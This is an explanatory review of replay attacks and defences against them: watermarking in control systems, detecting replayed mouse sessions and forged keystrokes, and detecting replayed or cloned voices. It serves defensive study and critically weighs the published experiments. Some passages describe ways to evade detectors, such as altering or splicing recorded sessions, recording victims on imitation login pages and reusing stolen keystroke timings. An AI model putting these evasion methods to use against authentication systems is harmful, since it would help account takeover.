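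Their formulas show that, for the tank, a stronger secret signal exposes replays faster but raises the cost of control. If the signal has half the variance of the normal prediction error, the average squared error during a replay roughly doubles, to 2.04 times its normal value. An alarm that adds up 50 readings and has a 1% false positive rate then catches about 90% of replays, but the cost of control more than triples. A signal with a fifth of that variance raises the cost by only 42%, but the alarm needs about 700 readings to catch the same share, which takes nearly 12 minutes at one reading per second.

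A detector would need fewer readings if it looked for the particular errors that a replay should produce, instead of only checking whether errors are larger than usual. The defender can calculate those errors because it knows which random values it sent. Liu and colleagues describe the optimal test of this kind and the most efficient way to distribute the random signal among a plant's actuators. Other designs apply the signal only some of the time to reduce its effect on the plant's performance.

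Yaghooti and colleagues show that replays are easiest to detect when the interval between sensor readings is neither very short nor very long. As the interval shrinks towards zero, each reading becomes noisier and the alarm loses its ability to detect replays. Very long intervals also hurt detection because control gets worse. The researchers illustrate this with a simulation of a hovering quadrotor drone.

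Another design watermarks the sensor readings. Each sensor encodes its output and the controller removes the encoding, which does not reduce control performance when there is no attack. However, Chen and colleagues note that schemes of this kind require the sensor and controller to stay synchronised, using either information shared in advance or an extra communication channel.

### Three results from 2026

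Most of this theory covers linear plants, but many real machines behave linearly only near one operating point. Chen and colleagues extended it to a class of nonlinear plants. Without a watermark, the alarm can fail much as it does for linear plants, because the effect of the filter's starting state fades over time. For plants with a watermark, they derive an upper limit on the alarm signal in normal running and a lower limit during a replay. If the lower limit for replays is above the upper limit for normal running, a threshold between the two gives no false alarms and no missed replays. This requires noise that stays within known bounds and a watermark that isn't periodic, since a replay could otherwise line up with the watermark's cycle.

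They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with one joint. In the example they plot, the alarm signal never reached the threshold during a replay without a watermark. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of several designs, with two limits on how far the watermark could disturb the arm. With the looser limit, the alarm caught every replay. With the tighter limit, it caught between 69.5% and 99.6%, depending on the type of random signal and on whether they had optimised the controller and filter along with it, and average detection delays ranged from 6 to 13 seconds. The guarantee of no missed replays evidently did not hold at the tighter limit, so achieving it requires letting the watermark disturb the machine more.

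*Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (Schlor and Allgöwer, 2026) proves that the probability of an undetected replay is zero, but its method protects commands, not sensor readings. A plant sends encrypted readings to a cloud server, which computes the commands without being able to read the data. The plant shuffles together copies of the real reading and artificial ones, which are sine waves of secret frequencies. It knows the correct response to each sine wave, so it can check those responses before using the real command.

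A server that replays old responses would have to start the replay a whole number of periods later, and it has no access to the periods. For most frequencies, the sampled wave never repeats exactly.

The proof assumes exact computation. Common encryption schemes for this purpose introduce small errors, so the plant must accept responses that are nearly right, and the probability that a replay goes undetected is no longer zero. For example, if the plant tolerates a timing error of 1% of a cycle in either direction, a replay that starts at a random time has about a 2% chance of matching one wave and about a 0.04% chance of matching two unrelated waves. The proof also assumes that the server replays its responses to the sine waves. A server that guessed which signals were real could replay old responses to those alone and compute the others correctly. By Schlor and Allgöwer's formula for selective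 tampering, with four real copies and four sine waves it would have a 1 in 70 chance of guessing correctly. It would have to guess again each time the signals were reshuffled.

The third result is that a replay attacker needs to know little about the system. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (Eslami, Yu and Pirani, 2026) compares three attacks on a car's steering. Like *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012), it classifies attackers by what they know about the system, what they can read and what they can change. Replay is the only one of the three attacks that needs no model of the car's dynamics. The attacker does need access to the sensor channel, and also to the steering commands to push the car off course directly.

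In a simulation by Eslami and colleagues, a hatchback weaves from side to side while its control unit receives ten seconds of old motion readings and the attacker changes the steering angle. The readings look normal although the car is no longer following its course. Measuring both the car's rate of turn and its sideways acceleration rules out one of the other attacks completely, but it doesn't stop a replay, because the attacker can record both. They leave detection to future work, so they show that the attack is feasible but not that it would get past a watermark.

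### Where the proofs stop

All these results assume steady operation, which is the attacker's best case because old readings then fit the present conditions. If a plant is starting up or a car is entering an unfamiliar bend, the recording probably won't fit the current commands, and the ordinary alarm is more likely to detect the replay.

The watermark calculations also need an accurate model of the plant. If the model is wrong, live readings produce large prediction errors too, and the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms. Liu and colleagues say obtaining the parameters can be "troublesome and costly". They describe an algorithm that learns the parameters while generating the watermark and provably converges to the best design.

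Secrecy is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, the device that acts on the plant adds random values that the sensor doesn't know. An attacker who learned these values and knew the plant's equations could subtract the old response from the recording and add the new one, and the partly fabricated result would pass. According to Liu and colleagues, *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, found that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme fails against a stronger class of attacker and proposed using several watermarks. Stuxnet's code ran inside the controller, so if that controller had generated a watermark, the malware might have been able to read it.

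To apply the same method to Ana, the bank would need equations that predict how her pointer responds to a small change on the page and how much it varies when nothing changes. The predictions would have to be accurate enough to distinguish her response from her normal variation. The tank reacts to a little extra heat in the same way from day to day, and the controller can repeat the test hundreds of times. But Ana may hurry, hesitate or ignore the change, and she leaves after a few clicks. A web page can still move its buttons at random and check whether the pointer follows, but the bank has to estimate from experiments how often people and replays pass such a test.

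Asking someone to smile or turn their head doesn't make their face more predictable. Light reflected from a face follows physical laws, so a phone could flash random colours and look for them in the video. But the phone has much less accurate information about the lighting in the room, the person's skin and the exact distance to the face than an engineer has about a heating valve.

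## Experiments with recorded mouse movements and typing

Nobody has equations that predict how a particular person will move a mouse, so researchers have to measure it. They ask people to use a web page, replay some of the recorded sessions, and count how often a detector can tell the replays from the other sessions. A session-replay bot is a program that records a person's visit to a website, including mouse movements, and plays it back later. Sadeghpour (2023), in *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced ‘Session-Replay’ Web Bots*, ran a series of experiments with such bots at York University in Toronto, taking the attacker's side and the defender's side in turn. Criminals' bots are hard to obtain, so Sadeghpour helped to write new ones, and it is unclear how closely these resemble the bots criminals use.

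### How closely people repeat themselves

Searching past sessions for near matches works only if people don't match their own earlier sessions as closely as a replay would. This is a concern at a bank, where customers do much the same thing at every visit. Sadeghpour and Natalija Vlajic, who supervised the thesis, measured how close people come in *ReMouse Dataset* (2023). They paid 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play a simple game for five minutes. Each round had six steps of clicking and dragging objects on a page and counted as one session.

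Two sessions rarely last equally long, so it makes little sense to compare their measurements one by one in order. Sadeghpour and Vlajic used dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches two recordings in time to align them as closely as possible. The method pairs every point in one recording with at least one point in the other, keeps the points in order, and adds up the distances between paired points. The score is the smallest total any such pairing can give.

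Suppose Ana's pointer is 0, 5, 20 and 20 centimetres from the left edge of the screen at four successive moments. A copy that starts one moment late gives 0, 0, 5 and 20. Moment by moment, the two differ by 0, 5, 15 and 0, a total of 20. DTW pairs Ana's 0 with both zeros in the copy, her 5 with the 5, and both her 20s with the copy's single 20, so the score is 0. Now suppose Ana repeats the movement herself, giving 0, 1, 7 and 18. The best pairing matches her original 0 with the new 0 and 1, her 5 with the 7, and both 20s with the 18. The distances are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, so the score is 7.

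Real paths also have a vertical coordinate, but the principle is the same. A score of 0 means the pointer visited the same points in the same order, though not necessarily at the same speed.

Longer sessions produce larger totals, so Sadeghpour and Vlajic divided each score by the time the sessions took. The closest two sessions by one person then scored 20.38, and the closest two by different people scored 21.94. An exact copy would have scored 0, which is good evidence that an exact repeat is suspicious. But the two human figures are so close that the score is little help in telling who made a session, and a slightly altered copy of Ana's session could look much like a stranger's independent attempt at the same task.

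Sadeghpour and Vlajic go further and conclude that two people "cannot generate the same or similar-looking sessions" when they do the same task. Their data can't support that conclusion, because they looked for the closest pair in only one sample. Larger samples will contain closer pairs, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sessions. Two thousand sessions form about 2 million pairs, and a million sessions form about 500 billion. Practice also matters. The players generally got faster from round to round, and in the example they plot, successive paths also grew more alike. The players had been playing for only five minutes, whereas a bank's customer may have been logging in on the same page for years.

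### An exact copy and an altered copy

ReBot, the York group's basic bot, replays a recorded session in a real browser window. The replayed paths had a DTW distance of 0 from the originals, and their speed was about 92% accurate for slow movements and 98% for fast ones. On the original game page, the bot captured and replayed only two-thirds of clicks, so Sadeghpour changed the game to have players mostly hover over objects instead of clicking on them. This was reasonable for a study of movement, since the bot could handle the few clicks a minute that most websites involve. But the change also removed a way to detect the bot, since a defender of the original page could have looked for missing clicks.

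In January 2023 another 100 paid participants played the new version for ten minutes each. Meanwhile the researchers, acting as the attacker, visited the page ten times and had ReBot replay each visit three times.

The first attempt to find these 30 replays failed. Sadeghpour turned each path into a picture, extracted its features with a network trained on photographs, and plotted them on a map where similar sessions should lie close together. Only 4 of the 30 replays landed exactly on their originals. Tiny differences between two paths can change the pictures considerably, and the pictures left out speed.

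The next detector used the measurements in their original order. Comparing every pair of sessions is slow when each session has thousands of measurements, so a neural network first compressed each session into 64 numbers. This network, an autoencoder, learns to compress by rebuilding the full session from the 64 numbers and correcting its errors. The detector then compared the compressed sessions by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers drawn as arrows. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, or 100%, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and score 0.

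With the threshold set at 100%, all 30 replays matched their originals. In a later run on data that again included the 100 participants, no two human sessions matched at 100%, so there were no false alarms. These results suggest that exact replay is easy to catch if the website has the original on file.

An attacker's obvious response is to stop sending exact copies. RanReBot, the randomised successor to ReBot, replaced parts of each recorded path with slightly different smooth curves. Sadeghpour again recorded ten visits and replayed each three times. None of the 30 altered replays matched its original at 100%, and the detector missed all of them.

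This result depends on the threshold as well as the bot. A threshold of 100% catches only copies that look identical after compression. A threshold of, say, 98% might have caught many of the altered replays, but it might also have matched two visits by the same honest customer. A bank needs to know how much more closely altered replays resemble their originals than an honest customer's visits resemble each other, and a test at 100% doesn't measure that.

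Sadeghpour instead trained a classifier on sessions labelled as human or replayed. It judges each session alone, so it doesn't need the original for comparison. Its accuracy was 86% with the 30 altered replays and rose to 93% after Sadeghpour produced 60 more replays of the same ten visits to balance the data. In the final test set of 418 human sessions and 238 replays, the classifier wrongly flagged about 38 human sessions (a false positive rate of 9%) and missed about 6 replays (a false negative rate of 2.5%).

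Over a third of the sessions in that test were replays, far more than most websites would expect. If replays made up 1% of 10,000 sessions, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 97 or 98 of the 100 replays and wrongly flag 891 of the 9,900 human sessions. Only about one in ten flagged sessions would be a replay. A bank could respond to such a flag by asking for a second proof of identity, but it would hardly be justified in locking the account.

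The 93% is probably also too high for new attacks, because all 90 replays came from the same ten visits. Each visit contained several rounds of the game, and the data held nine altered copies of every round. Sadeghpour used about two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. If the split was random, the probability that a replay in the test set had none of its other eight copies in the training set was (1/3)^8, or about 1 in 6,600. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise these ten visits. The attacker's original sessions were labelled "human", but a model that memorised the paths and classed them all as replays would still get nine copies right for every original it got wrong.

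A more favourable explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise marks left by the altered curves or the playback software. Such marks would be useful evidence until an attacker altered the paths differently. Testing the classifier on new recordings, altered by a method absent from its training data, would show which explanation is right.

Sadeghpour also tried an attack that generated new paths instead of modifying old ones, using a generative network called TimeGAN trained on 30 of the attacker's sessions. After training on examples of both kinds, the classifier separated the generated sessions from human ones without error in a dataset of 2,003 sessions. Sadeghpour attributes this to TimeGAN's unsatisfactory output, which seems right, and a better generator would presumably be harder to detect. The thesis nevertheless concludes that replays "cannot escape detection" by the classifier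 however much an attacker randomises them. This is too strong, because 2.5% of the altered replays did escape and the experiments covered only one way of altering them.

### Moving the buttons

Sadeghpour's last defence used the page's layout as a challenge. Each time a visitor loaded the page, the server moved the visible objects by at most 2% of the window's width and 5% of its height. A person sees where a button is and moves the pointer there, but a replayed recording moves it to where the button used to be.

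The moving layout should help a defender in two ways. Replays may miss their targets, and genuine visits should differ more from one another, which allows a higher threshold for flagging visits that are too similar. If the difference score between any two of a customer's genuine visits is never below 11, the bank can flag everything below 11, and an attacker has to distort a recording more to avoid detection.

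Ten people tried the page with and without the movement. Sadeghpour took the smallest DTW distance between each person's repeat sessions and averaged these minimums. The average rose from 6.16 on the fixed page to 11.51 on the moving one, a large increase for such small shifts, though ten people are too few to show how it would vary across a bank's customers. Even the fixed-page average is far above 0, the distance for an exact copy, but it is also far below 20.38, the smallest distance between any one person's sessions in *ReMouse Dataset*. These scores evidently depend on the set-up, so a bank would have to choose a threshold for each page.

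Sadeghpour then repeated the full contest on the moving page, with 100 new participants, ten attacker visits and 100 altered replays. The classifier did worse than before, with an accuracy of 86%, a false positive rate of 16% and a false negative rate of 12.3%. Sadeghpour suggests that randomness in both the page and the replays made it harder for the model to find a pattern. The result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 93%, because the people, the recordings and the proportion of replays had also changed.

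A simpler reason may be that none of the classifier's seven features describes where the objects on the page were. The features cover such things as the time, the pointer's position and the state of the mouse buttons. Moving the objects therefore only added noise to the data, and the model could not detect that a pointer had gone to an empty part of the page, which is the evidence that moving the objects creates.

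A website could check directly whether each click lands on its button. In a window of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, Sadeghpour's limits let a button move up to 38 pixels sideways and 54 pixels up or down. Suppose an attacker recorded a click at the centre of a button 100 pixels wide and 40 pixels high, and that every position within the limits is equally likely. When the recording is replayed on a newly arranged page, the click lands on the button about 30% of the time. With four such buttons, each moved independently, all four clicks land less than 1% of the time. Larger buttons would weaken the check. If the button were 200 pixels wide and 120 high, the replayed click would still land on it after any sideways shift and most vertical ones.

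The check needs no stored original, so it would work even the first time an attacker used a recording. But the attacker's software can read the new layout as easily as the browser can, and could alter the recorded path to match. The defender would then have to look for signs of alteration again, although the attacker would have to alter every session instead of sending unaltered copies.

In all the York replays, the attacker recorded visits made in person to the same page that was later targeted, so the defender always held the originals. Sadeghpour explicitly leaves out the case in which malicious code records a victim, which is what happened to Ana. If Ana's session had reached the bank on Monday, a similarity match could still catch Thursday's copy, and the bank could tell from the dates which of the two to distrust. But if the code had recorded her on another website, the bank would have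 no original to compare with the copy.

### Recordings from the same site and from another

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots* (2026), a study in *IEEE Access*, used mouse data collected on two websites that the researchers built. They tested defences against software-generated movements, replays on the site where the data was recorded, and replays on the other site. The study is the most informative of the experiments for a defender because it links each success and failure to where the attacker got the data.

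The researchers tried machine-learning models that score a session's movements, DTW comparisons with earlier sessions, and a fixed rule about the pattern of clicks. The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a session, such as whether the pointer's average speed is above a certain value. The random forest is supervised, meaning that it learns from examples labelled as human or bot.

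The random forest caught all the generated movements. Software that invents a path has to get the speed, curves and pauses right at the same time, and a model trained on examples of its mistakes can learn to spot them. A DTW comparison is little help against an invented path, because there is no stored original to match. Sadeghpour's classifier also had its only perfect score against generated sessions. Both results are consistent with the distinction between genuine and fabricated data, since harvested data contains no invented movement for a model to detect. The results apply only to the generators that the researchers tested.

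The researchers found DTW "essential and effective" against a replay on the same site. Scoring models are as likely to accept an exact copy as the original, and the clicks are in the right places because the page is the same. The only sign of a replay is that the site has received the same data before. DTW is well suited to detecting this repetition because it tolerates small delays in playback, like the late start in Ana's example.

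When a replay comes from the other site, the original isn't on file, so comparing recordings won't detect it. The movements are human, but they were made for a different task. If an attacker records people scrolling and clicking on a headline on a news page, then replays this on a login page with two text boxes and a button, the clicks miss the boxes. In their survey *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics*, Khan, Devlen and colleagues (2022) distinguish plain mouse movement from "widget interactions", which also take into account the link or button a person is aiming at. Data on widget interactions exposes a recording from the wrong page. The *IEEE Access* researchers found that a simple, fixed rule about clicks was a workable defence without a trained model.

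The random forest also caught most of the replays from the other site, because the two sites' tasks differed in complexity. Unsupervised models, which learn only from normal sessions, struggled to detect these replays. A person reading the news moves the mouse in an ordinary way, and a model trained without examples of the attack may give little weight to the mismatch between those movements and the page. Companies that rely on spotting unusual behaviour may therefore miss new attacks.

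| Attack | What worked | The evidence it used | When that evidence disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated movement | Random forest | The movements differ from a person's | The generator becomes good enough |
| Replay on the same site | DTW | The session nearly repeats one on file | The site never received the original, or the copy differs too much from it |
| Replay from another site | Click rule, and usually the random forest | The clicks and movements suit another page | The two pages are very alike |

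The last column shows what an attacker would try next. If someone recorded people on a convincing imitation of the bank's login page and replayed each session once, unaltered, all three defences would lose the evidence they rely on. The random forest could use differences between the study's two websites, but two nearly identical login pages would give it much less to detect. Moving the buttons might still help, because it doesn't depend on where the recording was made.

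The researchers recommend combining the defences, and their results support this, but false alarms accumulate. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of honest visitors and any one flag stops a session, the bank stops nearly 3% of honest visitors. A bank might accept that rate for a large transfer but not for every visit to the home page.

### Typing, and sessions built from pieces

Replaying recorded input predates these studies. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) used mouse and keyboard behaviour to detect blog bots, programs that post spam and malicious links as comments. According to Sadeghpour, one of their bots recorded a person filling in a comment form and later replayed the mouse movements and keystrokes on the same form. Sadeghpour objects that the researchers assumed real visitors would never produce similar sessions. That assumption is more reasonable for a comment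 form, where people write something different each time, than for a login page, where Ana types the same password every time.

A blog bot only has to look human, but someone who breaks into Ana's bank account may also have to type like Ana, if the bank compares the typing with a stored profile of hers. Such systems measure how long a person holds down each key and how long they take to move to the next. *Snoop-Forge-Replay Attacks on Continuous Verification with Keystrokes* (Rahman, Balagani and Phoha, 2013) tested an attack in which someone steals some of these timings and uses them to type different text. The targets were systems that keep checking, during a session, that the account's owner is still at the keyboard.

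If malware records Ana typing "banana" and "thank", it captures her timing for b to a, a to n and n to k, which is enough to type "bank" in her rhythm. The result lies between a replay and a forgery, because it uses her genuine timings for a word she never typed. Rahman and colleagues found that such forgeries got through far more often than strangers typing in their own way, which was then the usual test of these systems. All four verification methods they examined were vulnerable, and even 20 to 100 stolen keystrokes could be enough for an effective forgery.

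The attack also weakens the defence of asking the user to type a new sentence each time. The attacker needs only the timings of the letter pairs in the sentence, even though the number of possible sentences is enormous. Spoken numbers have the same weakness.

It may not matter much where the attacker records the victim. For *When Your Fitness Tracker Betrays You*, Eberz, Lovisotto and colleagues (2018) collected five kinds of biometric data from 30 people in a variety of situations and measured how well data from one situation predicted a person's features in another. Mouse movements, touchscreen gestures and eye movements carried over fairly easily, while heart signals and walking patterns changed less predictably.

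This result is consistent with the *IEEE Access* one because the two concern different questions. A recording of Ana from a shop's website may have the wrong clicks for her bank's login page, which a simple rule can detect. But an attacker can still learn from it how sharply she tends to curve her pointer's path, and build that into a session with the right clicks. A bank that relies on her style of movement to identify her therefore has to worry about every site that records it, not just its own.

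In *SCRAP*, Solano, Lopez and colleagues (2020) joined fragments of recorded mouse movement into new sessions. These sessions worked against a wider range of models than adversarial examples did and were harder to defend against. An adversarial example exploits the weaknesses of a particular model, so it may fail against another, whereas fragments of real movement pass as real with any model that classifies movement by how human it is.

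A website that compares whole sessions with old ones may miss a session assembled from ten fragments, each copied from a different recording, because the result may differ greatly from every original. The website could search for matching fragments instead, but short movements have fewer points at which to differ, so honest customers will match one another more often, especially on simple movements such as from the password box to the button below it.

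## Experiments with recorded voices

Suppose Ana's bank also lets customers log in to its app by speaking. An attacker doesn't need malware to copy her voice, because anyone within earshot can record it. But unless the attacker can inject audio into the app, the recording has to pass through a loudspeaker and a second microphone, both of which change the sound. Since 2017, researchers have run public contests to measure how reliably software can detect those changes.

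### How a system compares voices

When Ana enrols, she speaks a few sentences and a neural network reduces them to a list of numbers that describes her voice. At each login, the network does the same with her new speech, and the system accepts her if the two lists are similar enough. *STEP* (2026), a study of tampered speech models, tests a system of this kind. It compares the two lists using cosine similarity, the measure Sadeghpour applied to mouse sessions.

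Engineers design the network to respond to what stays constant in a person's voice and to ignore changes of microphone or room. This is convenient for honest customers, but it also helps an attacker, because the recorded voice is Ana's own and the system tends to ignore the distortion that a loudspeaker adds.

A separate detector therefore has to look for signs of playback. Researchers usually report its equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where it rejects live speech as often as it accepts replays. A detector with an EER of 20% rejects one live sentence in five and accepts one replay in five, while guessing gives 50%. Researchers find this threshold using the correct answers, but a bank has to choose one in advance, so a deployed detector may do worse than its EER suggests.

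*The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*, by Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues, reports how much replay harms a speaker-verification system that has no replay detector. The system's equal error rate (EER) was 1.76% when impostors spoke in their own voices and 31.46% when they played recordings of the person they were impersonating.

### From the mouth to the second microphone

Live speech travels from Ana's mouth through a room to her phone's microphone. Replayed speech first travels through another room to the attacker's microphone, and then comes out of a loudspeaker. *Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (Neri, 2026) describes the traces that these extra steps can leave. The room where the attacker records the speech adds echoes, and the room where the loudspeaker plays it adds more. The attacker's microphone and the loudspeaker each strengthen some frequencies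 and weaken others, and the loudspeaker also adds distortion. Ana's phone changes the sound too, but it also does this to live speech.

In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) played one sentence through two loudspeakers and recorded both versions on the same phone. Each loudspeaker weakened the high frequencies in its own pattern, particularly above 4 kHz. A detector trained to recognise one pattern may not recognise the other.

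A device with several microphones can also use the direction of the sound to help detect a replay, because a mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound differently. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (Neri and Virtanen, 2026) uses small differences between the microphones' signals to map where the sound energy came from. Neri and Virtanen argue that an attacker can't easily fake these spatial patterns.

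Most of these traces can also occur in live speech. A customer using a cheap headset in a tiled bathroom will produce plenty of echo and distortion, while an attacker with studio equipment in a quiet room may add very little.

### The ASVspoof contests

ASVspoof is a series of public contests for research teams to build detectors for attacks on speaker verification. The 2017 contest was the first to cover replay. Its organisers started with phrases that volunteers had recorded on Android phones, and contributors played copies aloud and recorded them again. *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, by Delgado, Todisco and colleagues, lists 26 environments, including balconies, homes, offices and a canteen, along with 26 playback devices and 25 recording devices. The training data covered only three combinations of environment, playback device and recording device, while the final test had 57.

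Of the 49 detectors that teams submitted, the best had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.73%, and the average was about 26%. Only 20 did better than the organisers' own simple detector, which had an EER of 24.77%. Kinnunen and colleagues found that replays made with good equipment were generally harder to detect.

Researchers disagree about which part of the chain matters most. *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2017) identifies the device as the main influence. Delgado and colleagues point to the acoustic environment, but their figures are inconclusive. With an improved detector, the EER rose from 16.7% in noisy environments to 21.9% in quiet ones, and from 10.8% with poor recording devices to 17.8% with good ones. The playback device made little difference.

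The 2017 data also had a flaw: some original recordings contained stretches of perfect digital silence, which playback and re-recording filled with faint noise. A detector could therefore recognise some originals by that silence alone. When the organisers corrected this in 2018, the EER of their own detector hardly changed, but other detectors may have relied on the flaw more. Chettri's *Voice biometric system security* describes a network that performed about as well as the contest's winner but relied heavily on the first few milliseconds of each recording, so it may have learned how the files in this collection began rather than how loudspeakers sound.

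The organisers wanted more control in 2019, so they simulated the replays in software. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes 27 types of acoustic setting and 9 types of replay. The test used the same types as the training data, but with different rooms and devices. Simulation produced plenty of data cheaply, but *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports later analysis showing that the detectors had adapted too closely to the simulation and generally did worse on replays in real rooms.

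In the 2021 contest, teams trained their detectors on the simulated data from 2019, and the organisers tested them on recordings from nine real rooms, with three microphones and six positions in each. Each detector's score combined its mistakes with those of the speaker-verification system, and lower scores were better. A perfect detector would have scored 0.12, and all the submissions scored substantially worse. Good microphones, good loudspeakers and recording close to the victim all made replays harder to detect.

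Two details of the 2021 contest make its results harder to apply to a bank. First, the "live" speech also came from a high-quality loudspeaker in place of a person, so the detectors had to distinguish speech played once from speech played twice. They might do better or worse with people speaking live. Second, the ten best detectors did noticeably worse when the organisers removed the pauses from the recordings. Background sound in a pause can be legitimate evidence of playback, but an attacker could remove the pauses too.

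### Deepfakes played aloud

An attacker who has no recording of the right words can generate them with software that imitates Ana's voice. Many detectors look for faint marks that such software leaves in the sound. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether playing the fake aloud and re-recording it hides those marks. Its dataset, ReplayDF, contains 132.5 hours of re-recorded human and synthetic speech in six languages, made with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone.

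All six publicly available detectors did worse on the re-recorded speech. The researchers then retrained the best of them on five other datasets in turn. The most successful version had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. It caught 82% to 100% of the original fakes, depending on the software that made them, but only 41% to 66% of the re-recorded ones.

The likely cause of the drop is the way the loudspeaker, room and microphone reshape the sound. Ordinary background noise doesn't explain it, because adding noise to the original files changed the accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Müller and colleagues measured the reshaping for each set-up and applied it to the training data. Retraining on this data reduced the EER to 11.0%. A bank would probably see less improvement, because the researchers measured the same set-ups that they used in the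 test, whereas a bank doesn't know which loudspeaker an attacker will use.

The same detector accepted 97.7% of the re-recorded human speech. This is correct in ReplayDF, where the detector's task is to decide whether a human or a machine produced the words. But a stolen recording of Ana is also human speech, so a detector like this would nearly always accept it. The bank needs to know whether speech is authentic, which a test for genuine speech can't establish.

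Playback therefore hides signs of synthesis but adds signs of playback. Poor equipment makes a replay of real speech easier to detect, but Müller and colleagues found that fakes tended to be harder to detect when the re-recording was poor. An attacker playing a fake can easily choose equipment to get past a bank that checks for only one kind of sign, but has to compromise if the bank checks for both.

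In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) tested detectors on real speech, cloned speech, and re-recorded versions of each. Detectors were supposed to accept only real speech that had not been replayed. The best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.27% when the speakers, cloning software, devices and rooms were familiar, and 11.86% when all of these were new.

The 11.86% is an average over three kinds of attack, and the detector did much worse on one of them. At that threshold, it caught 99.7% of the cloned speech and 97.1% of the replayed cloned speech, but only 67.6% of the replayed real speech, even though it was also rejecting about 12% of live speakers. Replayed real speech contains no signs of synthesis, so the detector can rely only on signs of playback.

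### Results from 2026

He and colleagues achieved the best result on the *EchoFake* test, reducing the EER under new conditions from 11.86% to 3.05%. Their detector checks separately whether a human or a machine produced the speech and whether it was played back. To detect playback, it combines features from a large pretrained speech model with a traditional measurement of the sound's frequencies. Without this measurement, the EER rose to 8.11%.

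The table compares this result with two others. The figures for Neri and Virtanen cover only replays of real speech, and the other figures combine replays with cloned speech.

| Study | EER in familiar conditions | EER in new conditions | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neri and Virtanen, best method compared | 6–14% | 14–24% | The room or vehicle |
| Zhang and colleagues, best detector | 0.27% | 11.86% | Speakers, devices, room and cloning software |
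| He and colleagues | 0.53% | 3.05% | The same |

The 3.05% result doesn't hold for every collection of recordings. When He and colleagues tested the detector they had trained on *EchoFake* on another collection, ReplayDF, its F1 scores for telling replayed human speech from replayed synthetic speech were only about 38% and 40%. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of identifications that are correct. In a separate test, they trained the detector on a large Chinese collection, and it correctly identified replayed synthetic speech 97% of the time when only the cloning software was new, 83% when the loudspeakers and microphones were new, and 74% when both were new.

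Retraining a detector for each new place doesn't solve the problem either. Neri trained one in four settings in turn (outdoors, a quiet enclosed space, a lounge with music and television, and a moving vehicle) without keeping the earlier recordings, since companies can't store personal data such as speech indefinitely. After training on new settings, the detector's EER in earlier ones rose by nearly 19 percentage points, and its average EER at the end was 24%. Neri's own method, which keeps a separate sound-processing stage for each setting, reduced that average only to 23%.

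These results support using playback detection as one signal among several, but not as the only protection for an account, because the attacker chooses the loudspeaker and often the room.

### Asking for a new phrase

The bank can also ask Ana to read out a phrase it has just chosen. *ChaRVoC* (2026) notes that some voice-login systems already do this to prevent replay. The check stops an attacker who has only a voicemail message or a recording of last week's login, however good the recording is, because the words are wrong.

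A random phrase gives less protection if the attacker can assemble it from pieces. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes an early experiment in which researchers joined recordings of single digits. The system, which had no playback detector, had wrongly accepted 1% of impostors for male voices and 5% for female ones. With the joined recordings, these figures rose to 89% and 100%.

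Voice cloning weakens the defence further, because the attacker no longer needs a recording of every word. Zhang and colleagues note that current software can imitate a voice convincingly from a few seconds of speech. One of the programs in their dataset can generate speech as a continuous stream, so a short deadline for answering may not help much either. They tested finished recordings, not live answers to prompts, so their results don't show how often such an attack would succeed. But a correct phrase in Ana's voice is no longer good evidence that Ana spoke it. The bank again has to detect synthetic or replayed speech, although the prompt still blocks attackers who have only an old recording.

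### Blowing on the phone

Another approach is to ask for a physical act that a loudspeaker can't perform. *BlowLive* (Chekole, Halim and colleagues, 2026) asks the user to blow on the phone while it plays a steady 20 kHz tone, which is too high for most people to hear. The moving air shifts the frequency of the tone that reaches the microphone through the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing ambulance's siren. A loudspeaker can reproduce the sound of blowing but creates no comparable stream of air.

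The researchers collected 554 live blows and 558 playbacks from 50 people. With one threshold for everyone, the system accepted 5.56% of the playbacks (about 31) and rejected 13.72% of the live blows (about 76). A separate threshold for each person worked much better because people blow with different strength. The system then accepted none of the playbacks and rejected 1.08% of the live blows (about six).

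This is a very good result for a phone without extra hardware, but it comes from a small test. Even if all 558 playbacks were independent, a true acceptance rate of about 0.5% could have produced no acceptances. Each person also provided only about 11 live blows, which is not many for setting a personal threshold. Chekole and colleagues expect the check to stop synthetic blows as well, but their liveness results cover only playback.

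### Audio that never passes through a loudspeaker

These error rates don't apply to attackers who inject a recording directly into a call or an app, because the sound doesn't pass through a loudspeaker or a second room. The 2017 contest came closest to testing this, with three set-ups in which a wire connected the playback device to the recorder. Delgado and colleagues found that these replays were among the most harmful to speaker verification, making it nearly as unreliable as guessing. Even a wired replay converts the recording to an electrical signal and back, which can alter it slightly, whereas a copied file need not change at all.

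Kinnunen and colleagues write that an exact digital copy of a genuine recording would be "indistinguishable using any method". This is true of methods that examine only the sound, and it agrees with the false-positive limit. But as they also point out, a system can compare new audio with recordings of earlier logins, as it can with mouse movements.

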